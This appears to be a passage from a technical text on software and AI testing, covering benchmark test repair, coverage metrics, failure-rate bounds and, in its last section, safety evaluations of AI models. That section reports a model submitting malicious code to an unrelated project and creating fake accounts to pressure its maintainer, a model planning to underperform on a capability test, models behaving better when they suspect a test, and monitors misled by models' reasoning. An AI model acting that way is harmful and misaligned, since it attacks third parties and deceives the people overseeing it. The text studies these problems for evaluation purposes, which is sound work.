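The SWE-bench tests are harder to check because the programs are large and a wrong patch may look reasonable. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Yu also led the earlier UTBoost audit.

The method has two stages and relies mainly on the language model GPT-5. In the first stage, GPT-5 read the issue, the developers' gold patch and the existing tests, and wrote additional tests. It then revised any that depended on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Another program identified the lines of code that the patch could affect but the tests never ran, and GPT-5 wrote tests for those lines.

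In the second stage, the model wrote up to two patches per task that were meant to be wrong but still pass the existing tests. One task was to make a program accept "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The model's patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The existing tests tried only "NO" and "no", so the patch passed.

Three language models then voted on whether each patch was relevant to the issue and whether it was equivalent to the gold patch. GPT-5 wrote a test to reject each wrong patch that had passed the tests, and loosened the tests that equivalent patches had failed.

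Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78 percent. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The tests from UTBoost had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Most of this effect came from the simplest step, the first batch of additional tests, which rejected at least one patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had never run raised the number of such tasks to 198, and using the wrong patches raised it to 251.

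### Were the rejected patches wrong?

Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, but some may be correct solutions that differ from the gold patch. One task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text, but 25 agent patches do not. The new test supplies a number as the password, so all 25 fail. This failure shows that the patches are incorrect only if Django has to accept numeric passwords.

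The researchers checked for this problem by hand and found new tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. One test required a program's output to be at most 42 characters long because the developers had happened to choose that limit. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the final results. Leaving out the 53 tasks would have reduced the number of rejected patches to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections.

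The paper reports 53 out of 500 as a "false-negative rate" of 10.6 percent, meaning the rate of false alarms. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is not an error rate for patches. It counts tasks with faulty tests, not correct patches that the tests rejected. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches by hand, but they sorted them by type of error and had no category for correct patches.

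The method also relies on language models to identify equivalent patches, and a mistake in either direction makes the tests worse. If the models label a correct alternative patch as wrong, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it, which creates a false alarm. If they label a wrong patch as equivalent, GPT-5 may loosen a good test until the patch passes.

There is some evidence that the models do this well. On a random sample of 100 patches, their verdicts agreed with human ones 98 percent of the time. In one case, GPT-5 explained in detail how it had broken the drawing of grid lines in a plotting library, but it had only deleted a comment, and the judges correctly called the patch equivalent. Older models were much worse at similar work. When Shu and colleagues asked GPT-4, from 2023, whether pairs of Java functions were equivalent, its accuracy averaged across equivalent and non-equivalent pairs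 was 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. Small models trained specially for the task reached about 80 percent.

But the 98 percent agreement may overstate how well the judges can tell equivalent patches from non-equivalent ones. GPT-5's patches were meant to be wrong, so most of the 100 were probably not equivalent, and a judge that always answered "not equivalent" could have agreed with people most of the time. Separate agreement rates for equivalent and non-equivalent patches would be more informative. And if the judges' errors were as strongly correlated as those in Kohli's panel, their three votes would provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

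It is therefore safer to treat the 2,184 rejections as patches that need a second look. The examples leave little doubt that many of them are wrong, but such cases are often hard to decide. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study of SWE-bench Verified in which people examined 77 patches that had passed but behaved differently from the gold patch. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51.

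### Repair by experts

Dan and colleagues relied more on people. After two rounds of repairs to the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, they ran two audits with AI agents. In the first, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and the developers' solution. In the second, four agent setups attempted every task, and a judge model decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The audits flagged 200 tasks as possibly faulty, including 39 that only the second audit caught.

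Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags, or about two hours per flagged task. They found that the flag was mistaken in 45 tasks. A final review of the whole benchmark then changed 340 more tasks.

The engineers' main rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour a test requires, but not explain how to program it. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents used the folder name, "Sample.app", as the instructions seemed to require, but the test expected "Sample". The engineers added to the instructions that ".app" should be removed, and all five systems they then tried solved the task.

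A second engineer checked such a repair by blind re-implementation, writing a program from the new instructions alone without having seen the original task or the developers' solution. The repair was accepted only if this program passed the hidden tests. The program is another control solution, and a better one than the developers' solution, because its author could not have copied details that the instructions left out.

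In all, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| **The instructions give away part of the solution or tests** | 18 | 4 |
| **The instructions contradict the tests** | 10 | 5 |
| **The tests require something the instructions do not mention** | 119 | 22 |
| **The tests are too weak or check incidental details** | 1 | 33 |
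| **The grading program or its environment is faulty** | 228 | 19 |
| **Other** | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | 391 | 89 |

Many of the 228 grading repairs only stopped the grader from running tests it didn't need, and 15 tasks had their instructions reworded even though there was no defect to fix. The total of 480 therefore does not mean that two thirds of the tasks gave wrong verdicts.

Most of the repairs fixed false alarms. The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded nearly all the tasks whose tests they found too weak. Blind re-implementation cannot find weak tests, because a correct program passes both weak and strong tests.

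Estimates of how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks have weak tests vary widely. Dan and colleagues classed 34 of the 731 tasks this way, or about 5 percent. OpenAI's engineers had put the figure at 9.4 percent. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 of the tasks, the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97, or 65 percent. That figure may be too high, because they chose only tasks that some agent had passed and counted a task even if the new tests rejected a single patch, perhaps for behaviour that nobody had asked for. However, an agent that only reads the tests can easily overlook a missing case, which would make an estimate too low. The true figure is probably between the lowest and highest estimates.

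The best system solved 99.4 percent of the tasks on the repaired benchmark. This is good evidence that few false alarms remain, since a false alarm would have made a correct solution fail. The score doesn't show whether the tests miss faults, because weak tests would also produce a high score.

### A random sample of the passes

A random sample of the passes can show how many faults the tests miss. In the earlier example of 10,000 tests, 200 of the 9,510 passes were wrong. If a tester reviews 300 passes chosen at random, the expected number of wrong ones is

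300 × 200/9,510 ≈ 6.3

The chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − 200/9,510)^300 ≈ 0.0017

or about 0.2 percent. A careful tester is therefore almost certain to discover that the tests miss faults, after reviewing only 3 percent of the passes.

The tester can also use the sample to estimate how many wrong outputs the whole suite contains. If the tester finds six, the best estimate is 190, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 70 to 410. If the tester finds none, the suite may still contain up to about 95, because a sample of 300 can only rule out rates above roughly 1 percent.

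These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who recognised only half of the wrong outputs would find three on average, and would find none about 4 percent of the time. A reviewer who recognised all of them but also marked 1 percent of the right outputs as wrong would report about nine, three of them by mistake. When faults are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can distort the estimate.

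These estimates hold only for a random sample, not for passes chosen because they look suspicious. Review time depends on the task. Reviewing 300 outputs would take 25 hours at five minutes each, or 600 hours at two hours each, the time the engineers spent per flagged task.

### What the methods find and cost

| Method | What it finds | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control solutions** | Graders that fail everything, pass everything or can be cheated in a known way | Errors on any other solution | A few runs per task |
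| **Mutation testing** | Missing inputs and weak assertions | False alarms, and faults unlike the seeded ones | Many runs, plus sorting out equivalent mutants |
| **OASIs** | False alarms and missed faults in an assertion | Mistakes the person shares with the program | About 12 minutes of human work per assertion |
| **SWE-ABS** | Plausible wrong patches that pass | Its own false alarms, unless people check the new tests | $2.50 per task, plus checking by hand |
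| **Expert repair** | Unfair tests, unclear instructions and broken graders | Many weak tests | About two hours per flagged task |
| **Random audit** | The share of passes that are wrong | Most of the individual faults | A few hundred reviews |

A tester with little time should start with the controls, which take almost no time and can expose errors that affect every score. If the score matters, a random audit of the passes should come next, because it is the only method in the table that estimates how far missed faults have raised the score. If the audit finds too many missed faults, seeded faults can help to show where the tests are weak.

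### Does every check need another check?

All these methods seem to need an oracle of their own, because someone has to know that the control solution is right, that a mutant is not equivalent, or that a reviewed output is wrong. If nobody could be trusted to judge the original outputs, it is unclear why anyone should be trusted to judge the tests. Having someone check the reviewers raises the same problem, since that person's judgments would also need checking.

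Part of the answer is that the new question is often easier. Someone who deletes the rule about years divisible by 400 from a correct program knows that the changed program is wrong without working out what it returns for thousands of years. Similarly, the students and developers found it hard to judge whether an assertion is right for every input, but it is much easier to look at one input for which it fails. Most people shown 1057 and 0 can see that 1057 − 0 should equal 1057.

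The second check doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as it makes different mistakes. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Automatically generated tests disagreed with 16 of the labels. When the researchers rechecked those 16 cases, the labels were wrong in ten and the tests in six. Neither was a reliable oracle for the other, but comparing them exposed errors in both.

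This process can end without a verdict. In another study they cite, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers for each, and all five agreed on only 118. A sixth developer would not settle many of the other 71 if nobody has decided what the program should do. The remedy then is to decide, as the engineers did when they added the missing requirement to the Mac task, or to discard the test.

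The objection holds when every check relies on the same mistake, such as treating every fourth year as a leap year. The control solution then passies even though it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A mutant that returns false for 1900 is the only program that is correct for that year, but the tests kill it, which raises the mutation score. A second engineer working from instructions with the same mistake writes the same faulty program, which also passes. A random audit would find the error only if a reviewer looked up the calendar rule instead of relying on the instructions.

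## How can one tell whether a test suite is complete?

A test suite is complete if it covers the inputs and behaviours that matter. A complete oracle, by contrast, is one that passes every correct output. A suite that tests `isLeapYear` only on 2023 and 2024 can miss a fault in the rule about centuries, even if its oracle is perfect.

Testers can seldom try every possible input, so they need a rule for when to stop. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) calls such a rule an adequacy criterion, which testers use to decide whether the tests have exercised a program "enough". Early researchers hoped for a criterion that would guarantee finding any error. According to the survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), they soon recognised that no computable criterion meets their requirements and turned to practical approximations.

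### Code coverage

The best-known approximation is code coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur. Here is a faulty version of the leap-year program:

```
def isLeapYear(y):
    if y % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

A test of 2024 runs two of the three lines in the leap-year function. Adding a test of 2023 brings both line and branch coverage to 100 percent, and both tests pass. The function is still wrong for 1900 because it lacks the rule about centuries, and coverage tools measure only code that exists. Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage, since tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run.

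Weyuker pointed out that anyone who relies on coverage also assumes that the covered code gave the right results. If a programmer deletes every assertion from a suite, its coverage stays the same, but the suite can now detect little except crashes.

The oracle also affects which of two suites is better. Staats and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads a number at each step and should print the one from the step before, starting with 0. A fault makes it double each number as it stores it, so the error reaches the output one step later. The possible inputs are the 100 whole numbers from −49 to 50. One suite contains every one-step test, and the other contains a single two-step test chosen at random. The chance of detecting the fault is:

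| | Oracle checks the output | Oracle also checks the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| **All 100 one-step tests** | 0 | 1 |
| **One random two-step test** | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The single test is far better with the first oracle and slightly worse with the second. Staats and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare coverage criteria only if they use the same oracle for each.

### Neuron coverage

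Code coverage is almost useless for judging whether a neural network's test suite is complete. The behaviour that testers want to explore depends on the network's weights. The code multiplies inputs by those weights and adds up the results, and it runs the same lines whether the image shows a cat or a lorry. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks, and a single random input achieved 100 percent code coverage in most of them.

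Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines several numbers into one output. The tester rescales the outputs to run from 0 to 1, chooses a threshold t, and calculates

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t on at least one test / all neurons

Suppose a network has five neurons and the suite has two images:

| Neuron | Output for image 1 | Output for image 2 |
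|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **D** | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **E** | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates A and D, so coverage is 40 percent. Image 2 adds B and raises it to 60 percent. But with a threshold of either 0.25 or 0.75, image 2 adds nothing. Whether the second test seems worth running therefore depends on the threshold, which the tester had to choose. The calculation also doesn't use the labels, so coverage would be the same if the network had misclassified both images.

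Pei and colleagues argued that ordinary test sets leave unusual combinations of neurons untested. In their example, a network that distinguishes faces from cars has a neuron for noses and another for the colour red. A photograph of a clown would activate both, but few test sets contain clowns. Their tool searched for inputs that activated more neurons, and it found thousands of errors.

### Does neuron coverage help to find faults?

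DeepXplore searched for inputs that increased coverage and also made similar networks disagree, so the errors it found do not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that successes of this kind more likely came from the search for misleading inputs.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on eight networks. They started from standard attacks, which make small changes to an image to mislead a network, and added a term that spreads activity across more neurons. This gave them 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage. Coverage correlated positively and strongly with the attacks' success in only 2 of 64 results, and correlated negatively in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

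Attacks are only one source of errors, but other experiments had similar results. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with natural images that found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network misclassified. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares seven coverage measures in 210 combinations of measure, network, data and suite size, and concludes that the measures are not good indicators of fault detection.

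*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. A network may have neurons only for what it has learned. If a driving network never saw snow in training, it may have no neuron that responds to snow, and a test set without snow could then activate every neuron.

Some researchers defend neuron coverage. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, refine it to account for how important each part of the network is, and report that the refined measure is useful. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, but they don't call it useless, and they note that ordinary code coverage may not correlate with fault detection either.

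Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that a test suite's coverage differs from its power to reveal faults. A suite made only of unusual inputs might reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves out the ordinary cases. This is a fair objection to judging coverage only by the number of faults found, but a tester who has reached 90 percent neuron coverage still has little reason to think that few faults remain.

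### Distance from the training data

A tester can also measure how much the test inputs differ from the network's training examples, a difference called surprise. The tester records the outputs of many neurons for each training example and each test input, then calculates how far each test input's neuron outputs are from those of the training examples.

Surprise coverage turns these distances into a percentage. Suppose a tester divides the distances from 0 to 10 into ten equal ranges, and four test inputs have distances of 0.4, 0.7, 3.2 and 8.8. They fall into three of the ten ranges, so the coverage is 30 percent.

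To use surprise coverage, the tester has to set an upper limit on how surprising an input can be. An image of random static may be very far from every training example, but no camera would produce it. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) describes the aim as choosing inputs that are surprising but still within the range expected in use. The method also requires the training data and access to the network's neurons, which people who test a commercial language model from outside seldom have. The 210 comparisons, in which two of the seven measures were forms of surprise coverage, do not clearly show that it predicts faults any better.

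The division into ranges may look crude, but it has a purpose. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called NLC, which avoids thresholds and ranges by calculating how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim and colleagues object that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs make a neuron produce +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to

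(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite contains everything in the smaller one, so it can't be less complete. Yuan and colleagues tried to keep the score from falling by ignoring any test that doesn't raise it. But the score then depends on the order of the tests, since starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5 and starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets, the lowest score was up to 10.4 percent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

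### Deliberately faulty networks

Mutation testing, which seeds faults in ordinary code, also works for neural networks. The tool DeepCrime imitates mistakes that developers make when they build and train a network. The tester then checks whether the test set distinguishes the faulty network from the original. Because training involves chance, even two correctly trained networks differ a little. The tester therefore has to train several copies of each network and compare their accuracy, rather than rely on a single different answer.

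Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The standard test set detected 44 of them. A set of slightly altered photographs, which the original network still classified as before, detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such photographs made a weak test set. Kim and colleagues think they can be useful because the alterations bring the photographs closer to the point where the network would change its answer.

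Some of the undetected networks may have worked as well as the original, like equivalent mutants of a program. But the method is closer than neuron coverage to measuring what a tester wants, because it counts faults. Its main drawbacks are that testers must train many networks and guess which faults are realistic.

### Lists of behaviours

Suppose a hotel company wants to test a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. It could ignore the inside of the network and list what the model should be able to do. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this in 2020 under the name CheckList. The tester draws a grid with a row for each ability and a column for each type of test:

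| | Simple case | Change that must not matter | Change with a known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negation** | "The bed was not comfortable" is negative | Replace "was not" with "wasn't" | Adding "The staff were not friendly" must not make the rating more positive |
| **Names** | "Maria was a wonderful host" is positive | Replace "Maria" with "Aisha" | No test yet |

The second and third columns contain metamorphic relations, so they need no labels. The empty cell means either that a test is missing or that this type of test makes no sense there. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. However, the grid can't reveal a missing row. If nobody thinks to add a row for sarcasm, every cell may be full and the model may still misread every sarcastic review.

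For some language-model agents, the requirements to test are already written down. Developers give agents "skills", which are documents with instructions for a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) splits these documents into separate requirements, each with a condition and an expected behaviour. A test covers a requirement if the condition occurs, and the agent passes if it then behaves as expected. For example, one requirement is that an agent adding calculated values to a spreadsheet must use Excel formulas. If the agent adds no such values, the test hasn't covered the requirement. If it does add them, it passes if it used formulas and fails if it calculated the values elsewhere and pasted them in.

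Tan and colleagues applied the method to SkillsBench, a benchmark for such skills. Five combinations of agent and model covered only 39 to 46 percent of the requirements on average. An agent may therefore complete a task while using only a small part of the skill that the task seems to test.

These figures depend on a judge model's assessment of what each run covered. Its assessments of coverage matched people's in 89 percent of a sample, and in 82 percent when it also had to choose between pass and fail. The researchers then emphasised the instructions that agents had violated and reran the failed tasks up to three times. On average, 16 percent of the failed tasks succeeded, although some might have succeeded on a retry without the added emphasis.

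### Random tests from expected use

A tester can also give up trying to cover everything and estimate how often the system will fail in use. This requires a random sample of the inputs that users will supply. Suppose each use fails with probability p. If the tests are independent and the oracle is perfect, the chance that n tests reveal no failure is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose 3,000 tests reveal no failure. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

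(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

If a system's true failure rate were above 0.1 percent, it would pass 3,000 tests without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. When the number of tests, n, is large, the bound is roughly 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

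Most machine-learning systems make some mistakes in 3,000 tests, so this calculation is most useful for rare and serious failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The tests can also be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 3,000 runs would cost $15,000 to $45,000.

The bound changes if the oracle misses some failures. If it catches 60 percent of wrong outputs, the chance that a test reveals a failure is 0.6p instead of p. The equation becomes

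(1 − 0.6p)^3,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 0.001/0.6 ≈ 0.0017

The bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.17 percent, and the tester would need 5,000 tests to bring it back to 0.1 percent. If the oracle also fails 2 percent of correct outputs, as in the earlier example, 3,000 tests produce about 60 false alarms. Somebody has to examine each one and dismiss it correctly before the tester can say there were no failures.

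The tester also has to know the figure of 60 percent. The bound gets worse quickly as the oracle gets weaker:

| Share of wrong outputs the oracle catches | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.1% |
| **60%** | 0.17% |
| **17%** | 0.6% |
| **1%** | 10% |
| **0.1%** | 99.8% |

If the tester has no idea what share of wrong outputs the oracle catches, 3,000 passes put no bound on the system's error rate. Estimating that share on a weaker system may not help, since a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch.

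*The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) found that testers may still be able to establish a very low failure rate when some failures are missed, but that missed failures can limit their confidence in that rate. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the oracle can't recognise the system's failures at all, perhaps because its author misunderstood the task in the same way as the developers. Running more tests can't reduce that 10 percent, because such an oracle would pass all of them. Ammann and colleagues conclude that very high confidence requires strong assumptions about the oracle, and that testers are unlikely to be able to justify those assumptions.

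### When use changes

The bound holds only for the kind of use the tester sampled. Suppose 1 percent of a system's requests are in Portuguese, and the system fails on 5 percent of those and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 percent, and 3,000 random tests have a 22 percent chance of revealing no failure. If the company then launches the product in Brazil and half the requests are in Portuguese, the failure rate rises to 2.5 percent, 25 times the bound, although the system has not changed.

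A gradual change has the same effect. Ahuja and colleagues recommend comparing the data a model receives in use with its training data, and retraining the model when the two diverge. But the retrained model is a new system, so the old model's 3,000 passes don't bound the new model's failure rate. Attackers also break the assumption, because they choose inputs to make the system fail.

A list of behaviours can help. A tester whose list had a separate row for Portuguese could have run a few hundred tests in that language and found the problem before the launch. Random tests are better for estimating how often the system fails in current use, while planned tests are better for finding failures in situations that are rare now but may become common.

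### What would full coverage of an agent be?

Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding whether an agent's tests are sufficient. Developers use their own judgement instead. Some concentrate on unusual cases, some group similar requests and test a few from each group, and some read a sample of trajectories. Researchers have proposed several measures, mostly based on counting the parts of an agent that the tests use.

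Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, draw systems of several agents as a graph. One of their examples is an airline's customer service with three agents. The first receives every request and passes it to one of the others, which answer questions or change seats and can hand the customer back. The graph gives 13 things to test:

- whether each of the 3 agents takes part in at least one test
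- whether the 2 agents that may use a tool do so
- whether the system respects the 4 restrictions, such as the rule that the first agent may not change seats itself
- whether each of the 4 possible handovers happens

A restriction counts as covered only if there is explicit evidence, such as a blocked or refused attempt. If no customer gives the first agent a reason to change a seat, the absence of a seat change is not evidence that the agent follows the restriction.

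Across ten such systems, automatically generated tests covered 54 of 75 permitted uses of tools and 36 of 48 handovers. Requests designed to break the restrictions broke 23 of 248. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that even full coverage would not show that the answers are correct or safe, since the seat-booking agent could use the right tool and still book the wrong seat.

Bhardwaj proposes five scores, for the tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and models that the tests have covered. If an agent has ten tools and the tests use three, the tool score is 0.30. States are harder to count. Bhardwaj describes the number of possible states of a language-model agent as effectively infinite, so a tester has to group them before calculating a score. The score then depends on the grouping, much as neuron coverage depends on the threshold.

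Ordinary code coverage is useful for one part of an agent, the harness, which is the conventional code around the model that keeps records, runs tools and enforces limits. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. It concentrated on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads from it which tool to run. On average, the tests ran 44 percent of this code's lines and 41 percent of its branches, compared with 49 and 37 percent for the projects as a whole, so this code is not clearly less tested than the rest.

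When the researchers seeded faults in the same code, the tests caught an average of 34 percent of them. The best tests, from the programming agent Kimi Code, ran 93 percent of the lines but caught only 71 percent of the seeded faults. Some of the missed faults may not have changed the program's behavior, since the researchers did not exclude such faults, known as equivalent mutants. In other cases, the tests probably ran the faulty line without checking what it did.

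Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that generates tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in the current versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper appeared. Its tests caught 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, compared with two for the best competing tool.

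## What does it show when an AI system passes a safety test?

A developer can test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as being able to break into a computer network, and whether it behaves dangerously, such as by attacking people when nobody asked it to. The model passes if neither appears during the test. A pass is a false negative if the danger exists but the test did not reveal it.

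A strict grader is not the cautious choice in tests of ability, because it can make a model look less capable than it is, as when a programming benchmark rejects a correct solution. In a test of hacking ability, this kind of error makes the model look safer than it is. For example, the grader might reject a successful break-in because the model took an unexpected route.

### An attack during a test

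In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could attack computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

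In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
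|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 300 | 32% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| **Opus 4.8** | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 500 | 7% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| **Opus 5** | 500 | 1% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 300 | 0.3% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| **Opus 5.5** | 300 | 0% | Not permitted, or harmful |
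| **GPT-5.5** | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low figures in this table could be misleading for several reasons.

### A setup that holds the model back

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it sometimes prepared an attack and then stopped, mostly because of practical obstacles such as being unable to open an email account. Its score of 0 percent therefore doesn't show that it would refuse to attack if those obstacles were gone.

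Opus 4.8 wrote much longer reasoning than the other models, and 153 of its 200 runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could process. It had created a fake identity in 54 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often in longer exercises.

Poor instructions or missing tools can hide an ability in the same way. Success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may fail only because the tester set the task up badly. A model might also fail on purpose. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) reproduces a test in which the documents given to Claude 3.7 stated that a high biology score would prevent its release. The model worked out the right answers and planned to submit some wrong ones. It then wrote that this seemed to be a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the right answers.

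### Harm that a judge overlooks

A judge, usually a model, has to read the record of each run and decide whether the tested model did anything harmful. A judge that looks for stated bad intentions would miss many harmful runs. When models continued the July attack in a simulation, they wrote about possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model.

The written reasoning can also mislead the judge. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, about 90 percent of its answers cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. But many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. A judge that accepted this argument would also accept the attack. Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests. Its monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed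 one of them because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified.

After those incidents, Anthropic searched its records for others. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that catches only three in four such incidents on average would still find all four 32 percent of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to recognise than any still unnoticed.

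The figures in the table depend on a judge too. It was Claude Opus 5, which also classified its own runs.

### Conduct too rare to appear

The 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 is a single run out of 300. If that is its true rate, another 300 runs would have a 37 percent chance of containing no attacks. Opus 5.5 had no attacks in 300 runs, which is compatible with any rate up to about 1 percent. The difference between the two models could therefore easily be chance. The 300 runs were also three attempts at each of 100 exercises, so they covered fewer situations than 300 different exercises would.

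Rare behavior matters because people use models far more than testers do. If a model attacked somebody in one of every 1,000 long tasks on average, a test of 300 such tasks would include no attacks 74 percent of the time, but a million tasks would produce about 1,000 attacks.

### Safer models, or models that recognise the test?

The three newer Claude models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked in at most 1 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent for Mythos 5. But they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2 percent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as a test of alignment 45 percent of the time, and the newer models did so much more often.

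Anthropic may have made its newer models less prone to attack anyone, or the models may be better at recognising this kind of test and might still attack in a situation they took to be real. Either explanation would account for the low number of attacks in the simulation, so the attack rates can't distinguish between them, and both may be partly right.

The reasons the models gave also don't show whether the newer models are safer. The newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules, as a safer model would, but a model that behaved well only because it suspected a test could write the same thing.

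A model may recognise a test without writing so, and a tester can't rule this out by looking only at runs in which the model never mentioned a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B contained enough information for simple classifiers to tell test prompts from real ones. This doesn't show that the information affected the model's behaviour.

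A better experiment changes how strongly one model recognises a test and keeps everything else the same. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the evaluation company Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing this recognition increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. OpenAI also writes that recognition has influenced the results of alignment tests. So the second explanation is realistic, but these results do not show how much of the fall from 60 percent it accounts for.

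The two changes may have the same cause. Hobbhahn found that some alignment training, intended to improve a model's conduct, at least doubled how often the model recognised tests. In another training run, the rate rose from 2 percent in an early version of the model to 20.6 percent in a late one.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had believed they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated, but the target was a real person.

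### Why repeating a test may not help

More runs can reveal rare behavior only if the test is able to detect it. An example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on alignment theory, shows how a test can miss what it is meant to detect, however often someone repeats it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the tester chooses a smaller whole number a, called the base, and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

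A prime number passes for every base. Most composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, soon fail. For 15 and the base 2,

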